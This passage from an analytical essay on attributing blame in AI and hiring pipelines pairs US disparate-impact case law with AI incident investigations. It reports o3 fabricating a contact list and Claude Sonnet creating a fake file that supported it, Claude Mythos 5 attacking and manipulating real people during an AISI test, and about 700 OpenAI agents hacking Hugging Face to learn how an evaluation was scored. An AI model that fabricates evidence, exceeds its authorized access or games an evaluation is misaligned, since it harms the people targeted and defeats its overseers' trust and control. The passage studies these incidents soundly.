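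They treat missing and hard-to-classify records as problems to be solved by better record-keeping, and conclude that diffuse causation can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Better records would help an employer that had never saved the parser's output. But better records may help less when the decisive step is hard to identify, since the judges in Who&When had the logs and still usually chose the wrong step. In those cases the investigator needs to be able to rerun the system.

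Rerunning a case with one component changed at a time won't find a decisive component if there isn't one. Suppose five of the components in a hiring pipeline each lower an applicant's score by 3 points, for reasons that seem acceptable individually, and she misses the cutoff by 10. Correcting any one of them would still leave her 7 points short, so the reruns would not identify any of the five as a cause. An engineer would have to correct four to get her an interview.

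*DCFA* (2026), another method based on causal graphs, defines the decisive error in a failure that no single correction can prevent as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In this example all five reductions are equal, so the rule can't be used to pick one. If one component had taken off 4 points and the others slightly less, that component's error would count as decisive, even though correcting it alone would not have changed the decision. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of the five equal components a degree of 1/4, because three others must change before changing that one would alter the decision. This describes the situation better, but the engineer can't use it to decide which four to correct.

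Many failures that look diffuse have several decisive steps. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village experiment, in which agents from different companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping organize an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

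The Who&When rule would probably attribute the failure to o3, because its fabrication came first. But the search might have ended quickly if Sonnet had reported that it couldn't find a list, or if each shared file had been labeled with its creator and the supporting evidence. Labeling files this way could also prevent similar failures that start with another agent, so it may be a better fix than replacing o3.

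For truly diffuse harm, Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who will be accountable, such as the system's owner or the person who approved its use. Liability then doesn't depend on finding a decisive agent afterward. The employer could be accountable for the five small deductions because it chose to combine them, even if each was reasonable on its own.

### Two investigations of real incidents

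In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. One of the models involved was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* says the test gave the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme approaches. It adds that AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

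Any of these conditions could be a but-for cause, together with the model's own tendencies. AISI replayed the scenario to investigate further and published the results in October 2026 as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In one comparison, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, so a mistaken belief that the target was part of the test is unlikely to explain the behavior. When AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A failure to recognize the harm is therefore also an unlikely explanation.

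AISI also varied the model. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that the choice of model mattered. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so the comparison can't show whether they behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Replacing a whole model also changes many things at once, so it can't identify which part of the training mattered.

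Neither comparison shows how much the impossible tasks, the missing instruction or the disabled filters contributed. An investigator would have to change each of these alone and then in combination, since the impossible tasks might lead to an attack only when the filters are off. Even then, the replays would only estimate how often the model attacks under given conditions, and could not establish with certainty why it attacked on one occasion in July.

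The evaluation group METR investigated a larger incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board. METR found that about 700 joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

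There were so many agents that removing one would probably have changed nothing. The conditions they shared, such as the message board, the design of the evaluation and the models' training, are more likely causes. The investigators could learn much about the agents' behavior and reasoning from what had already happened, but to isolate the effect of one shared condition, they would need to run an experiment that changed it.

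METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to determine whether specific runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, had encouraged the misconduct. They would also check whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and outside researchers would need deep access to the developer's systems.

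## How employment law came to require that practices be separated

METR's investigators entered OpenAI with the company's agreement, but a rejected job applicant usually has to sue before seeing any of the employer's records. American judges and legislators have argued since the 1980s over how precisely that applicant must identify the part of the hiring process that caused the harm.

### Requirements with their own effects

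*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, hardly raised the question of separating practices. Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before 1965, the company let Black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four all-white departments. It dropped that policy in 1965 but made a high school diploma a condition of transfer out of Labor. On July 2, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a diploma. That September, it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests.

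The Supreme Court used figures from outside the plant to show that these requirements excluded Black workers. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58 percent of white test-takers and 6 percent of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the ones Duke Power used. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the employer had to show that any requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power could not show this, because it had adopted both requirements without studying them, and white employees who had never finished high school were doing well in the departments concerned.

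Either requirement alone would have excluded a new applicant who had no diploma and would have failed the tests, so neither was a but-for cause of the exclusion. The Court did not ask which requirement had excluded which people, and did not need to, because each was a written rule with its own measurable effect and the company could justify neither.

### A fair result from an unfair test

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a two-step promotion process. Employees of a Connecticut state agency who wanted to become permanent supervisors first had to pass a written test. The agency then chose among those who passed based on their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, their seniority. According to the appeals court, the agency also ran an affirmative-action program at this step, though the state disputed that description.

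| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promotion rate among those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% |

Black candidates passed the test at 68 percent of the white rate. Among those who passed, the agency promoted Black candidates at about two and a half times the white rate, which more than made up for the test:

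overall rate = pass rate × promotion rate among those who passed

This gives 0.542 × 0.423 = 0.229 for Black candidates and 0.795 × 0.170 = 0.135 for white candidates.

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued in April 1979. They had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. The state made the promotions more than a year later, about a month before trial. It argued that their overall result, the "bottom line," was a complete defense.

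The Supreme Court rejected the defense five to four. Justice William Brennan relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to classify employees in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The agency's second step had corrected the rate for Black candidates as a group, but it had not helped those who never reached that step. The state could therefore defend the test only by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

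Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that disparate impact is by nature a claim about groups. He said that since the four plaintiffs had used group figures to prove that the test was discriminatory, they could not stop the state from using such figures to show that the whole process was not. He also predicted that employers would drop their tests or turn to quotas.

In a footnote, Powell described another way to avoid liability for a test's disparate impact. An employer could make the score one factor in a single overall decision instead of using the test as a barrier. He thought that even on the majority's reasoning, a court would then look only at the final decisions. The agency could have promoted Black candidates only in proportion to their numbers, giving them about 7 of the 46 promotions instead of 11, without facing disparate-impact liability. The employer in the hiring example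 can likewise either reject everyone below a cutoff, which makes the score a barrier like Connecticut's test, or pass every score to the recruiter as one factor among several.

### Adding an interview to a test

Six years later, the Court considered a process with no formal steps in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988, published by FindLaw). Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, had applied for four promotions, all of which went to white employees. The bank, which had about 80 employees, had no precise criteria for these jobs and relied on the judgment of supervisors, all of them white. The lower courts held that Watson could challenge such a system only by proving intentional discrimination.

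The Supreme Court disagreed. The justices accepted that disparate-impact claims can cover subjective decisions, largely because they feared that employers would otherwise disguise their tests. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor imagined that Duke Power had kept its diploma and test requirements but added brief interviews. If any subjective element exempted a process from disparate-impact claims, the company could have given the test almost as much weight as before without risking a *Griggs* challenge.

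The justices divided over what a plaintiff must prove. O'Connor, writing for only four justices on this issue, said that a plaintiff is responsible for "isolating and identifying the specific employment practices" behind a disparity, especially when an employer combines judgment with tests. She worried that letting plaintiffs rely on statistics alone would push employers toward quotas, since many innocent causes can make a workforce differ from the surrounding population.

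Her two concerns are hard to reconcile. If an employer adds an interview to a test, a plaintiff may be unable to tell which one caused the harm, so a strict duty to isolate the practice could restore the protection that O'Connor wanted to deny employers. Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion joined by two other justices, similarly wrote that the duty must not shield an employer whose process is so poorly defined that nobody can identify a specific criterion. The evidence showed how this could happen, since one of the bank's supervisors testified that she had never received any guidelines, and another that "fifty or a hundred things" might enter into his decisions.

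### The duty to isolate

O'Connor's view gained a majority a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Two companies ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska during the summer. Most of the unskilled workers on the cannery lines were Filipinos hired through a union or Alaska Natives from nearby villages. The other jobs, such as machinist, cook and boat crew, nearly all paid more and went mostly to white workers, whom the companies hired during the winter. The two groups lived in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. At one cannery, three departments with better jobs hired 443 people between 1971 and 1980, and 3 of them were not white.

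Cannery workers sued in 1974. They blamed several practices together, including favoritism toward relatives, a preference for rehiring past employees, separate hiring channels for cannery and other jobs, a refusal to promote from within and a lack of objective criteria. Their main evidence was that the cannery lines were largely nonwhite, while the workforce in other jobs was largely white.

Justice Byron White, writing for a majority of five, first rejected this comparison. He thought a court should ordinarily compare the people in the better jobs with the qualified people in the labor market. The contrast inside the canneries depended partly on hiring line workers through the union, so the companies might have eliminated it by hiring them another way, without changing how they filled the better jobs. That was a good reason to doubt that the figure measured the effect of the disputed practices.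 Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, answered that figures for the general population were worse, because few people would accept seasonal work in remote Alaska, whereas the cannery workers had already done so and knew the industry.

White also held that, even with a proper comparison, the workers would have to show that each practice they challenged had a significantly disparate impact. He presented this as the counterpart of *Teal*, reasoning that if an employer cannot defend itself by pointing to a balanced bottom line, a plaintiff cannot win by pointing to an unbalanced one.

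The symmetry is imperfect because a fair total can conceal an unfair step, as in Connecticut, but an unfair total must have a cause. If the comparison already accounts for who is qualified and available, that cause is much more likely to be the employer's own process. Testing each practice separately can also miss the problem. In the earlier example of a scoring model and an assistant that were fair separately but not together, an expert who compared each component's rejection rates would find no disparity.

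White expected complaints that the new duty was too heavy. He replied that plaintiffs can obtain an employer's records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. Federal guidelines also required many employers to keep records of the effect of their selection procedures, and of each component's effect if the overall process showed a significant disparity. But White acknowledged in a footnote that the guidelines might exempt seasonal jobs, and Stevens pointed out in his dissent that the cannery companies had not kept such records, which no one disputed. White's answer therefore did not help the workers in this case. Blackmun, who also dissented, called practice-by-practice proof "impossible" for them.

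Stevens argued from ordinary tort law, in which a plaintiff must connect the harm to something the defendant did but need not show that it was the only or main cause. He thought evidence of many questionable practices should strengthen a claim. He also quoted the federal government's brief in support of the employers, in which the government accepted that if several factors combine to produce one decision and "it is not possible to challenge each one", a plaintiff may challenge the decision as a whole. The majority did not discuss that possibility, but Congress adopted a similar exception two years later.

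At least one of the practices, favoring relatives in hiring, might have met White's standard. Stevens noted the appeals court's finding that 332 of the 349 relatives hired in four upper-level departments between 1970 and 1975 were white. White would let the workers challenge such favoritism separately if they could prove that it existed and had a disparate impact.

The majority also made it easier for employers to justify their practices. Employers only had to offer some evidence of a business justification (a burden of production), while the plaintiff kept the burden of persuading the court. The practice had to serve a legitimate goal "in a significant way", but did not have to be essential. Stevens thought the majority had misunderstood the employer's argument. An employer who says that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary is offering an excuse, and the law normally expects whoever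 offers an excuse to prove it.

### A bill about missing records

Congress tried to reverse much of this decision the following year. *Appendix* (1990), in the New York Law School's *Journal of Human Rights*, reprints the final text of the bill. Under the bill, a plaintiff could challenge a "group of employment practices", defined as a combination of practices that produces one or more employment decisions. The employer would then have to prove that the group was necessary to the business, but could leave out any practice that it proved was not responsible for the disparity in whole or in significant part.

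One clause of the bill seemed to free plaintiffs from showing which practice in the group was responsible, but another still required them to identify it unless a court found, after discovery, that the employer had destroyed, hidden, refused to produce or failed to keep the records needed to do so. The cannery workers might well have qualified for this exception, but a plaintiff whose employer had kept perfect records would not have, even if the parts of the process interacted and no expert could separate them.

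President George H. W. Bush called it a "quota bill". But in his *Statement by the President* (1990), released two days before the veto, he offered to sign a bill that made employers prove business necessity. Both sides therefore agreed that *Wards Cove* should be overturned on that point, but they disagreed about how to define business necessity and what plaintiffs must prove before an employer has to justify its practices.

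In his veto message of October 22 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), Bush objected that a plaintiff often would not have to show that any of the employer's practices had caused a significant disparity. He also thought the definition of business necessity was too narrow. He argued that employers who could not defend legitimate practices in court would adopt quotas to avoid being sued.

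Bush's objection about causation overstated what the bill allowed. A plaintiff who could not identify a single practice still had to prove that the group of practices produced the disparity, and the bill stated that a statistical imbalance in the workforce was not enough by itself. He had a better argument about the bill's definition of a group, which was broad enough to include an employer's entire hiring process. If records were missing, an employer might have had to justify every part of that process or prove which parts were harmless, and the missing records could have made that proof difficult. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which supported the bill, also wanted Congress to make clear that this part of the bill was not meant to promote quotas.

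On October 24, the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, according to the official *Bill Summary & Status*. That was one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

### The compromise of 1991

The *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which became law that November, settled the dispute in terms that both sides could accept. Open Casebook's *Summary of Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989)* describes the Act as nullifying the effect of the decision. This is right about business necessity, which employers now have to prove. But the Act kept most of the rule that plaintiffs must isolate each practice, and added an exception with a different basis from the one in the vetoed bill:

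| | When a plaintiff can challenge practices together | Who has to persuade the court about business necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 1989 | No exception stated | Plaintiff |
| Vetoed bill, 1990 | The employer destroyed, hid, withheld or failed to keep the necessary records | Employer |
| Act of 1991 | The elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis" | Employer |

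The 1990 bill dealt with parts that a plaintiff could not separate because the employer had not preserved the evidence. The 1991 wording most naturally covers parts that nobody can separate because of how they work together. It does not mention records, so courts must decide whether a process can become inseparable merely because the employer never saved the data. For an AI system, the answer could determine whether an employer that failed to log its parser's output is better or worse off than one that kept everything.

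In the Act, Congress also took the unusual step of limiting courts to one piece of legislative history on the *Wards Cove* issues, a short interpretive memorandum in the Congressional Record for October 25, 1991. The memorandum states that practices may count as one if they are "functionally-integrated" and are components of the same criterion, standard, method of administration or test. Its example is the height and weight requirements for Alabama prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which were supposed to measure strength.

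The height and weight requirements in *Dothard* are an odd example of parts that nobody can separate, because the effect of each was easy to measure. The Supreme Court reported that the height requirement alone would exclude 33.29 percent of American women, the weight requirement alone 22.29 percent, and the two together 41.13 percent. The separate figures add up to 55.58 percent, so about 14 percent of women would have failed both requirements, and either one alone would have excluded them.

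Under the memorandum, practices therefore seem to be grouped together because they serve the same purpose, even when statistics can tell them apart. The statute's test is whether they can be separated for analysis. A parser and a scoring model might be inseparable under the statute because one depends on the other's output, but a court could doubt that they are components of the same test. Two questions in one personality test might be grouped together under the memorandum, even though an expert could calculate the effect of each. Later courts have had to work out how far the exception extends.

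### Who must show what, and in what order

The rules on causation are in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)(1)(B), and the provisions around it supply the rest of the sequence. Wherever the statute requires a party to "demonstrate" something, that party has to produce evidence and also persuade the court:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. A claimant who challenges several practices has to show this for each one.
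2. If the claimant shows that the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the process as one practice. The claimant then has to show that the process as a whole causes the disparity.
3. If the employer shows that a specific practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify that practice.
4. For any practice that does cause the disparity, the remaining issues are business necessity, which the employer has to prove, and a less harmful alternative, which the claimant has to prove.

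The claimant has to prove that the practices can't be separated, as well as proving causation. If the experts disagree and the judge can't tell whether the practices are separable, the claimant has to prove the effect of each one individually. This could decide the case in the example of two components that each rejected 40 percent of both groups, if the groups were men and women and Title VII therefore applied. The claimant would lose if the court judged each component by its own rejection rates, but if the court treated the components as one process, the claimant could show that it rejected women twice as often as men.

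The statute requires that a practice cause the disparity, but it doesn't specify a test for causation. A court that used the but-for test in the same example would find that each component caused the gap, so the claimant could succeed against each one without using the exception. A lawyer who asks an expert whether a component "has a disparate impact" should therefore specify whether to measure that component alone or to test the whole system without it.

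The third step helps employers, but it can also produce evidence against them. An employer that proves its parser did not contribute to a disparity has separated the parser from the rest of the process. This makes it harder for the claimant to argue that the parts are inseparable, but it may also narrow the search for the cause to the remaining components. An employer whose system is inseparable will have trouble using the third step, because it will be difficult to show that any one part was harmless.

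### The statute and the federal agencies

These rules remain in force, although the federal government has largely stopped supporting claims under them. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC moved to close workers' complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal funds, but the repeal did not change Title VII.

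The Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in the opinion that called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. Such opinions guide executive agencies but do not bind courts. Some critics also think *Griggs* misread Title VII from the beginning. In *Title VII's Classification Bar*, Morenoff (2026) objects that the Court deferred to the EEOC and cited only one provision of the law, in a footnote without explanation. That criticism matters less in practice than it would have before 1991, because Congress has since written the theory into Title VII (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a statute, and an employee can still sue an employer after the EEOC closes a complaint.

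The government's withdrawal makes it harder for employees to isolate a practice. When the EEOC investigates a complaint, it can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. Without an investigation, most claimants have to wait for discovery to get those records. But the stricter causation requirement that the Office of Legal Counsel favors would apply before discovery begins. In 1989, White defended a similar duty partly because plaintiffs could use discovery to meet it.

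## When courts treat a decision process as one practice, and how that applies to AI

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 left courts to decide when the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis". Federal appeals courts reached opposite results in two leading cases where employers left much of the decision to managers' judgment. One employer had loose rules and poor records, and the other had a written procedure with sixteen steps. An AI hiring system can resemble both processes, because code fixes the order of its steps but rejected applicants have no record of what each step did.

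### Promotions at Lufkin Industries

In *McClain v. Lufkin Industries, Inc.* (2008), a class of about 700 Black employees challenged how a Texas manufacturer assigned new workers and promoted people. After a trial, the judge found that leaving these decisions to a mostly white group of managers had a disparate impact. The Fifth Circuit threw out the claim about assignments because nobody had first raised it with the EEOC, but it upheld the finding on promotions.

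A union agreement governed promotions for hourly workers. Lufkin posted each opening, employees bid for it, and seniority was supposed to be the main criterion. But the agreement also let managers choose on ability, which the company's vice president of human resources agreed was a subjective judgment. The plaintiffs presented evidence that about half of all promotions had not gone to the most senior bidder. Managers also decided who received training, which could make a favored employee the best qualified. Attendance affected who could bid, but a supervisor could hide an absence by taking the employee off the schedule or using up a vacation day. Managers knew of no guidelines for salaried jobs.

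The plaintiffs' expert, Richard Drogin, used pools of eligible employees to calculate how many promotions Black employees would be expected to receive. They had received 127 fewer hourly promotions than expected, a difference of 7.61 standard deviations, which would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times. They had also received 8.85 fewer salaried promotions than expected, a difference of 2.02 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Lufkin's expert, Mary Baker, found no significant disparity in either group. Baker relied on bid data that the company had prepared for the lawsuit, and the trial judge rejected the data because more than half of the promotions were missing.

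Lufkin argued that Drogin should have excluded promotions that went to the most senior candidate, since those followed the seniority rule. Jones disagreed, because the plaintiffs were challenging the managers' freedom to decide when to follow that rule. Suppose managers applied seniority whenever the senior bidder was white and switched to ability whenever the senior bidder was Black. Every promotion by seniority would look proper, but the choice between the two rules would cause all the harm. Excluding those promotions would hide half that choice, much as the District's expert in *Davis v. District of Columbia* hid the choice of where to cut jobs. Jones rejected a similar argument about attendance for the same reason.

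The Fifth Circuit had never defined the conditions for inseparability, so Jones drew on the court's earlier remark that "tightly integrated and overlapping criteria" can make it hard to isolate one step. She also cited several trial court decisions, including *Stender v. Lucky Stores* (1992), which did not require the plaintiffs to identify a specific practice because the employer had no uniform criteria, did not follow its own procedures and had no written policies on promotion decisions. Jones treated inseparability as a question of fact and accepted the trial judge's answer because it was not clearly wrong. Another judge could perhaps have reached a different answer on similar evidence.

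### Sixteen steps at Cintas

In *Davis v. Cintas Corp.* (2013), Judge Danny Boggs of the Sixth Circuit considered a much more orderly process. Tanesha Davis, a store manager, applied in 2003 and 2004 for a job delivering and selling uniforms at a Cintas location in Wisconsin. The company's "Meticulous Hiring System" had sixteen steps, including a scripted screening interview, standardized tests, two in-depth interviews, a ride along a delivery route and a final interview. Applicants needed a driver's license and a minimum test score, but managers also had to judge qualities such as flexibility and tenacity.

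From 1999 to 2004, the location hired 78 men and 2 women for this job, according to Davis's expert, although women made up about a quarter of the applicants. Davis argued that the subjective elements of the system, taken together, had caused the disparity.

Boggs rejected this grouping. Title VII requires a claimant to show that "each particular" practice causes a disparate impact, and he took the singular wording to mean one step of the process. Sharing a feature such as subjectivity does not make several steps one practice. The hiring system itself could not be the practice either, because the statute distinguishes a practice from a decision-making process. Davis therefore needed the exception for processes whose elements cannot be separated.

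The trial judge had found the process separable because Davis got further in 2004, when she completed the route ride, than in 2003, when a manager turned her down after the screening interview. Boggs agreed that she had not shown the steps to be inseparable, since each interview had its own guide and different managers conducted interviews at different stages. Davis's lawyer pointed out that the same small group of managers conducted all the interviews at this location, so dividing the process into steps should not protect the company if those managers were biased. Boggs allowed that this "may be so", but Davis still had neither isolated a practice nor shown that she could not.

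Boggs also relied on *Grant v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2011), in which the Sixth Circuit expected plaintiffs to make some effort to isolate the practices behind a disparity in promotions and examine each one's effect. A claimant in that circuit who invokes the exception would be wise to have an expert try to separate the practices and explain why that fails.

The hiring figures did help Davis with a separate claim, that Cintas had intentionally discriminated against her in 2003. Boggs treated them as evidence of intent and sent that claim back for further proceedings. Disparate-impact claimants don't have to prove intent, but here that kind of claim was harder to make because Davis had to isolate a step in the hiring process.

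### Distinct steps and separable effects

Three features of the employers' processes seem to explain most of the difference between the results:

| | Lufkin | Cintas |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Seniority, ability, training and attendance overlapped | Sixteen steps, with a separate guide for each in-depth interview |
| Records | More than half of promotions missing from the bid data | Notes and test scores from particular stages |
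| Discretion | Managers could override the written rules | Managers used judgment within the steps |
| Result | One practice | Claimant had not shown the steps were inseparable |

The stage of each case mattered too. Lufkin was appealing after a trial, and the appeals court deferred to the judge who had heard the evidence. Davis lost before trial because she had not explained why the steps were inseparable. A better-prepared claimant might have fared better against Cintas, particularly with evidence about the managers who ran several of its interviews.

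An expert can count how many people leave at each step of a process, but the effects of the steps may not be separable, because what happens at one step may depend on another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job with two interviews. The first interviewer passes 50 of each, and the second passes 20 of the men and 10 of the women. An expert who compared pass rates would attribute the whole gap to the second interview. But if the first interviewer's notes mention young children, mostly when the applicant is a woman, and the second interviewer marks those applicants down, the gap depends on both interviews. Without the notes, the second interviewer would have passed 20 of each.

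Both interviews are then but-for causes of the gap, even though the first passed men and women at the same rate. By the standards applied to Cintas, this process would probably count as separable, since it has two distinct steps and a full record of who left at each. The trial judge's reasoning about Davis has the same weakness. Davis's two applications showed that someone could leave the process at different points, but not that the managers' decisions at those points were independent. If one manager conducts both interviews, the first can influence the second in ways that no notes record.

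A court could also make the opposite mistake with a company like Lufkin. Suppose Black employees lost 80 of the 127 promotions because the company overrode seniority and the other 47 because training was unequal, and each practice would have had the same effect without the other. The two effects would be separable, but nobody could show it from the company's records. A court that treated the process as inseparable would be responding to missing evidence. The vetoed 1990 bill had an exception based on missing evidence, but the 1991 Act does not.

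The Lufkin decision does not settle whether missing records are enough by themselves for a court to treat a process as one practice, because the managers' discretion also made the written rules a poor guide to what happened. An AI pipeline could raise the question without that discretion. If its code applies fixed rules but the employer never saved the parser's output, a claimant could not argue that anyone overrode the rules and would have to rely on the missing data or on how the components interact.

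### What a court can order when it has not found the cause

The trial judge in the Lufkin case had ordered the company to "cease and desist all racially biased assignment and promotion practices" and to ensure that Black employees received an "equitable proportion" of promotions. Jones vacated this injunction because it did not specify what Lufkin had to do. She acknowledged that a better one would be hard to write, because the plaintiffs had not been required to pinpoint the practices that caused the harm, and a broad order could interfere with legitimate promotion policies.

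Compensation is easier, because a court can calculate it from the total harm. Jones required the trial judge to calculate the wages lost from about 127 hourly promotions and nine salaried ones, then divide them among the class. The class had some 700 members, so the average share was about a fifth of a promotion. Like equal Shapley values, this method divides a loss without establishing how it arose. It also doesn't establish which employees would have won the promotions.

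To change future decisions, a court could order the employer to make its process separable. It could have required Lufkin to write down what counts as ability, record a reason whenever a manager passed over the senior bidder, and keep every bid. Such an order is specific enough to enforce and does not set a quota. After a year or two, the records might show which practice was responsible, and the court could then narrow the order.

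With software, an expert could also run last year's résumés through several versions of the whole hiring system, such as one without graduation years and one with a different scoring model. The court could then order a version that narrowed the gap and still selected qualified people. It would not need to know the original cause, because the test would measure the remedy directly. However, the recruiter's reaction to the new rankings would remain uncertain. As with edits to a model's layers, a successful fix also would not show which vendor was at fault.

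### The Workday litigation

Neither appeals court's decision binds the federal court in California that is hearing *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and never received an offer. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that some of the plaintiffs' rejections came within hours.

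Workday sells software and would not have employed Mobley, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, issued in July 2024, let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional role in hiring, including rejecting applicants, and that its software took part in the decision instead of merely applying their criteria. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government, but has since withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement.

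The agent theory makes a vendor's liability depend partly on what its component does. A parser that copies dates into fields would be closer to the spreadsheet, and a scoring model that ranks people would be closer to the system Mobley described. A court might therefore let applicants sue the maker of the scoring model but not the maker of the parser, even if the low scores were caused by a date the parser misread.

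The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a collective action. Lin treated the use of Workday's AI as a "unified policy" because she thought evidence common to all the applicants could show whether it harmed older people, even if employers weighed the recommendations differently or some showed no disparity. She left out anyone whose employer had screened applicants only by its own criteria.

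This ruling decided who could receive notice of the lawsuit. Lin compared the standard to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and refused to require more proof just because the parties had already exchanged some evidence. Workday could argue later that its AI does not work in a unified way, or that any disparity comes from employers' preferences.

The court has since made several rulings about which claims can continue:

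- In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers Workday's contrary argument weak. But two appeals courts have accepted that position, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), so a higher court could disagree with Lin. She dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to revise them, as HR Dive also reported.
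- In June 2026, she allowed the revised claims to proceed. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from California. They also alleged that software could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Under California law, Lin held, Workday can be liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She dismissed a new race claim, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for how it chose its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add them.
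- By early July, she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

In September, the plaintiffs also asked the court to certify class actions. Workday opposed this in November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both requests in March 2027.

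### A uniform policy and an inseparable one

None of these rulings decides whether the parts of Workday's system are separable. A policy is uniform if it applies to everyone in the group, and inseparable if nobody can analyze its parts individually. If a company gave every applicant the same test and interview, its policy would be uniform, but an expert could still measure the effect of each part. Conversely, an inseparable pipeline could differ from one employer to the next.

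According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's filings describe three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. From these descriptions, Fetch seems easy to isolate because it brings people back into consideration instead of grading new applications. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight could overlap, and a recruiter may react more strongly to two low scores than to one. Outsiders would need employers' settings and applicants' results to check.

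The answer could affect the claims differently, because the 1991 exception covers the plaintiffs' race and sex claims but not their age claim. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the stricter *Wards Cove* rule still applies to age claims. If the features cannot be separated, Black applicants could ask the court to treat the features as one practice. Older applicants rejected by the same software would have to persuade the court that the "AI recommendation system" is itself a specific practice.

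Workday's latest argument uses a rough version of a replacement test. In their declarations, the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday implies that outcomes should differ between the two groups if the features were causing rejections.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The plaintiffs cite figures showing that in 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product and made more than 27 million offers, or about 8 offers per 100 applications. Most applications therefore fail whether or not the features are on. If a feature halved an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8 to 4 percent, the share of unsuccessful applications would rise only from 92 to 96 percent. The people who wrote declarations are also unlikely to be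 typical, since repeated rejection is a reason to join the lawsuit. A useful test would compare older and younger applicants at both groups of employers and account for other differences between the employers.

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin suggested that graduation year could stand in for age when identifying people to notify. An expert might also use graduation year to estimate an age disparity, but some applicants leave it out, and they may fare differently from those who include it.

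### Whether an algorithm is itself one practice

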